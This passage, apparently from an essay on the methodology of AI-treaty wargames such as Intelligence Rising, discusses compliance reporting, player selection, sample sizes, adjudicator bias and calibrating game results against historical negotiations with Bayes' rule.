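They should also observe compliance without asking about it. Every turn, with or without a treaty, each team would fill in the same secret form saying how it was using its chips and researchers. A team that meant to cheat would keep entering its pre-treaty numbers. This avoids the defection check's problem of prompting players to consider cheating. The game also has to run for several more turns after the treaty, since a treaty that holds for half an hour of play may not survive the next change of government.

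Finding suitable players for the Chinese team may be the hardest practical problem. Former Chinese officials could be unwilling to take part, and foreign specialists know Beijing only from the outside. According to *Wargaming research*, professional designers worry about both how they select experts and the experts' bias during games, but they work only on the bias because they are unable or unwilling to address selection. If organisers invite the same three China specialists to every game, they also bring back Rubel's problem of artificial weight. Organisers could draw names at random from a longer list, and run the same game with some less expert teams to see whether expertise changes the result. It may not, since experts in Green's experiments were hardly better forecasters than novices.

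Experiments with random assignment need many games to detect a small difference. To have a good chance of detecting a change from 40 to 60 per cent agreement, researchers would need nearly 100 games in each of two conditions, or almost 2,000 people at ten players a game. For a change from 25 to 75 per cent, 15 to 20 games in each condition would probably be enough. Organisers should therefore first test the features most likely to make a large difference, such as reliable inspections or a ratifying team.

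Outside adjudicators bring their own beliefs, but organisers can measure how much these matter. Two panels could rule separately on the same written moves, using rules published in advance. If one approved 90 per cent of proposed treaties and the other 40 per cent, readers would know that the choice of panel mattered more than most of what the players did. Organisers could also show a panel the same move a month later to check whether it would make the same ruling. Downes-Martin and colleagues also want an independent review board to examine a game from its aims to its analysis.

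Before play, the facilitators and some outside experts should write down how many games they expect to end in agreement. If only the facilitators are right, they may know the game better, or they may have steered it. The record of their rulings could help show which. Players should also write down, before and after play, how likely they think a real treaty is, so that readers can see how much the game changed their forecasts.

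Publishing how every game ended takes little work and can change how far a reported result should move a forecast. Suppose an organiser runs five of the easier games and tells journalists about one that ended in agreement. At least one of the five would end in agreement 99.8 per cent of the time if a treaty were coming and 96.9 per cent of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so the forecast stays at about 5 per cent. A reader who thought the organiser had run only one game would have raised it to 7 per cent. Twenty-two of the published Intelligence Rising games were paid workshops, and some clients may want privacy, but a table could list the terms, timing and fate of each agreement without naming anyone.

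All this would take far more of people's time. A game with 30 people for five days uses 150 person-days, as much as 30 half-day sessions with ten people each. If the results of those short sessions have a correlation of 0.3, together they provide about as much information as three independent sessions, and agreement in 21 of the 30 would raise the forecast from 5 per cent to a little over 6. One agreement in the elaborate game would raise the same forecast to 24 per cent if that game's rates were 60 and 10 per cent. Whether any design achieves such rates would have to be tested.

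Trials on past negotiations could begin to show how much a game result should change a forecast. Historians would choose some talks that produced a treaty within a year of a shock and some that did not. The failures might include the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The organisers would change the names, dates and technology, but keep the deadlines, the domestic opposition and what each side stood to lose. Someone who did not know the outcome should write the briefing, using only documents from before the talks ended. Afterwards, the organisers would ask players whether they had recognised the case and exclude any game in which they had.

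These trials would give a direct estimate of both rates in Bayes' rule, at least for governments that have already started to talk. Suppose 20 games are based on successful talks and 20 on failures. If players agreed in 14 of the first group and 10 of the second, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.4, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.4, so the game might be worthless as evidence. If they agreed in 12 of the first group and 2 of the second, the ratio would be 6, with a plausible range from about 1.5 to 23. One agreement in an AI version of that game would then put the forecast between 7 and 55 per cent. More past cases would narrow the range, if historians could find enough of them.
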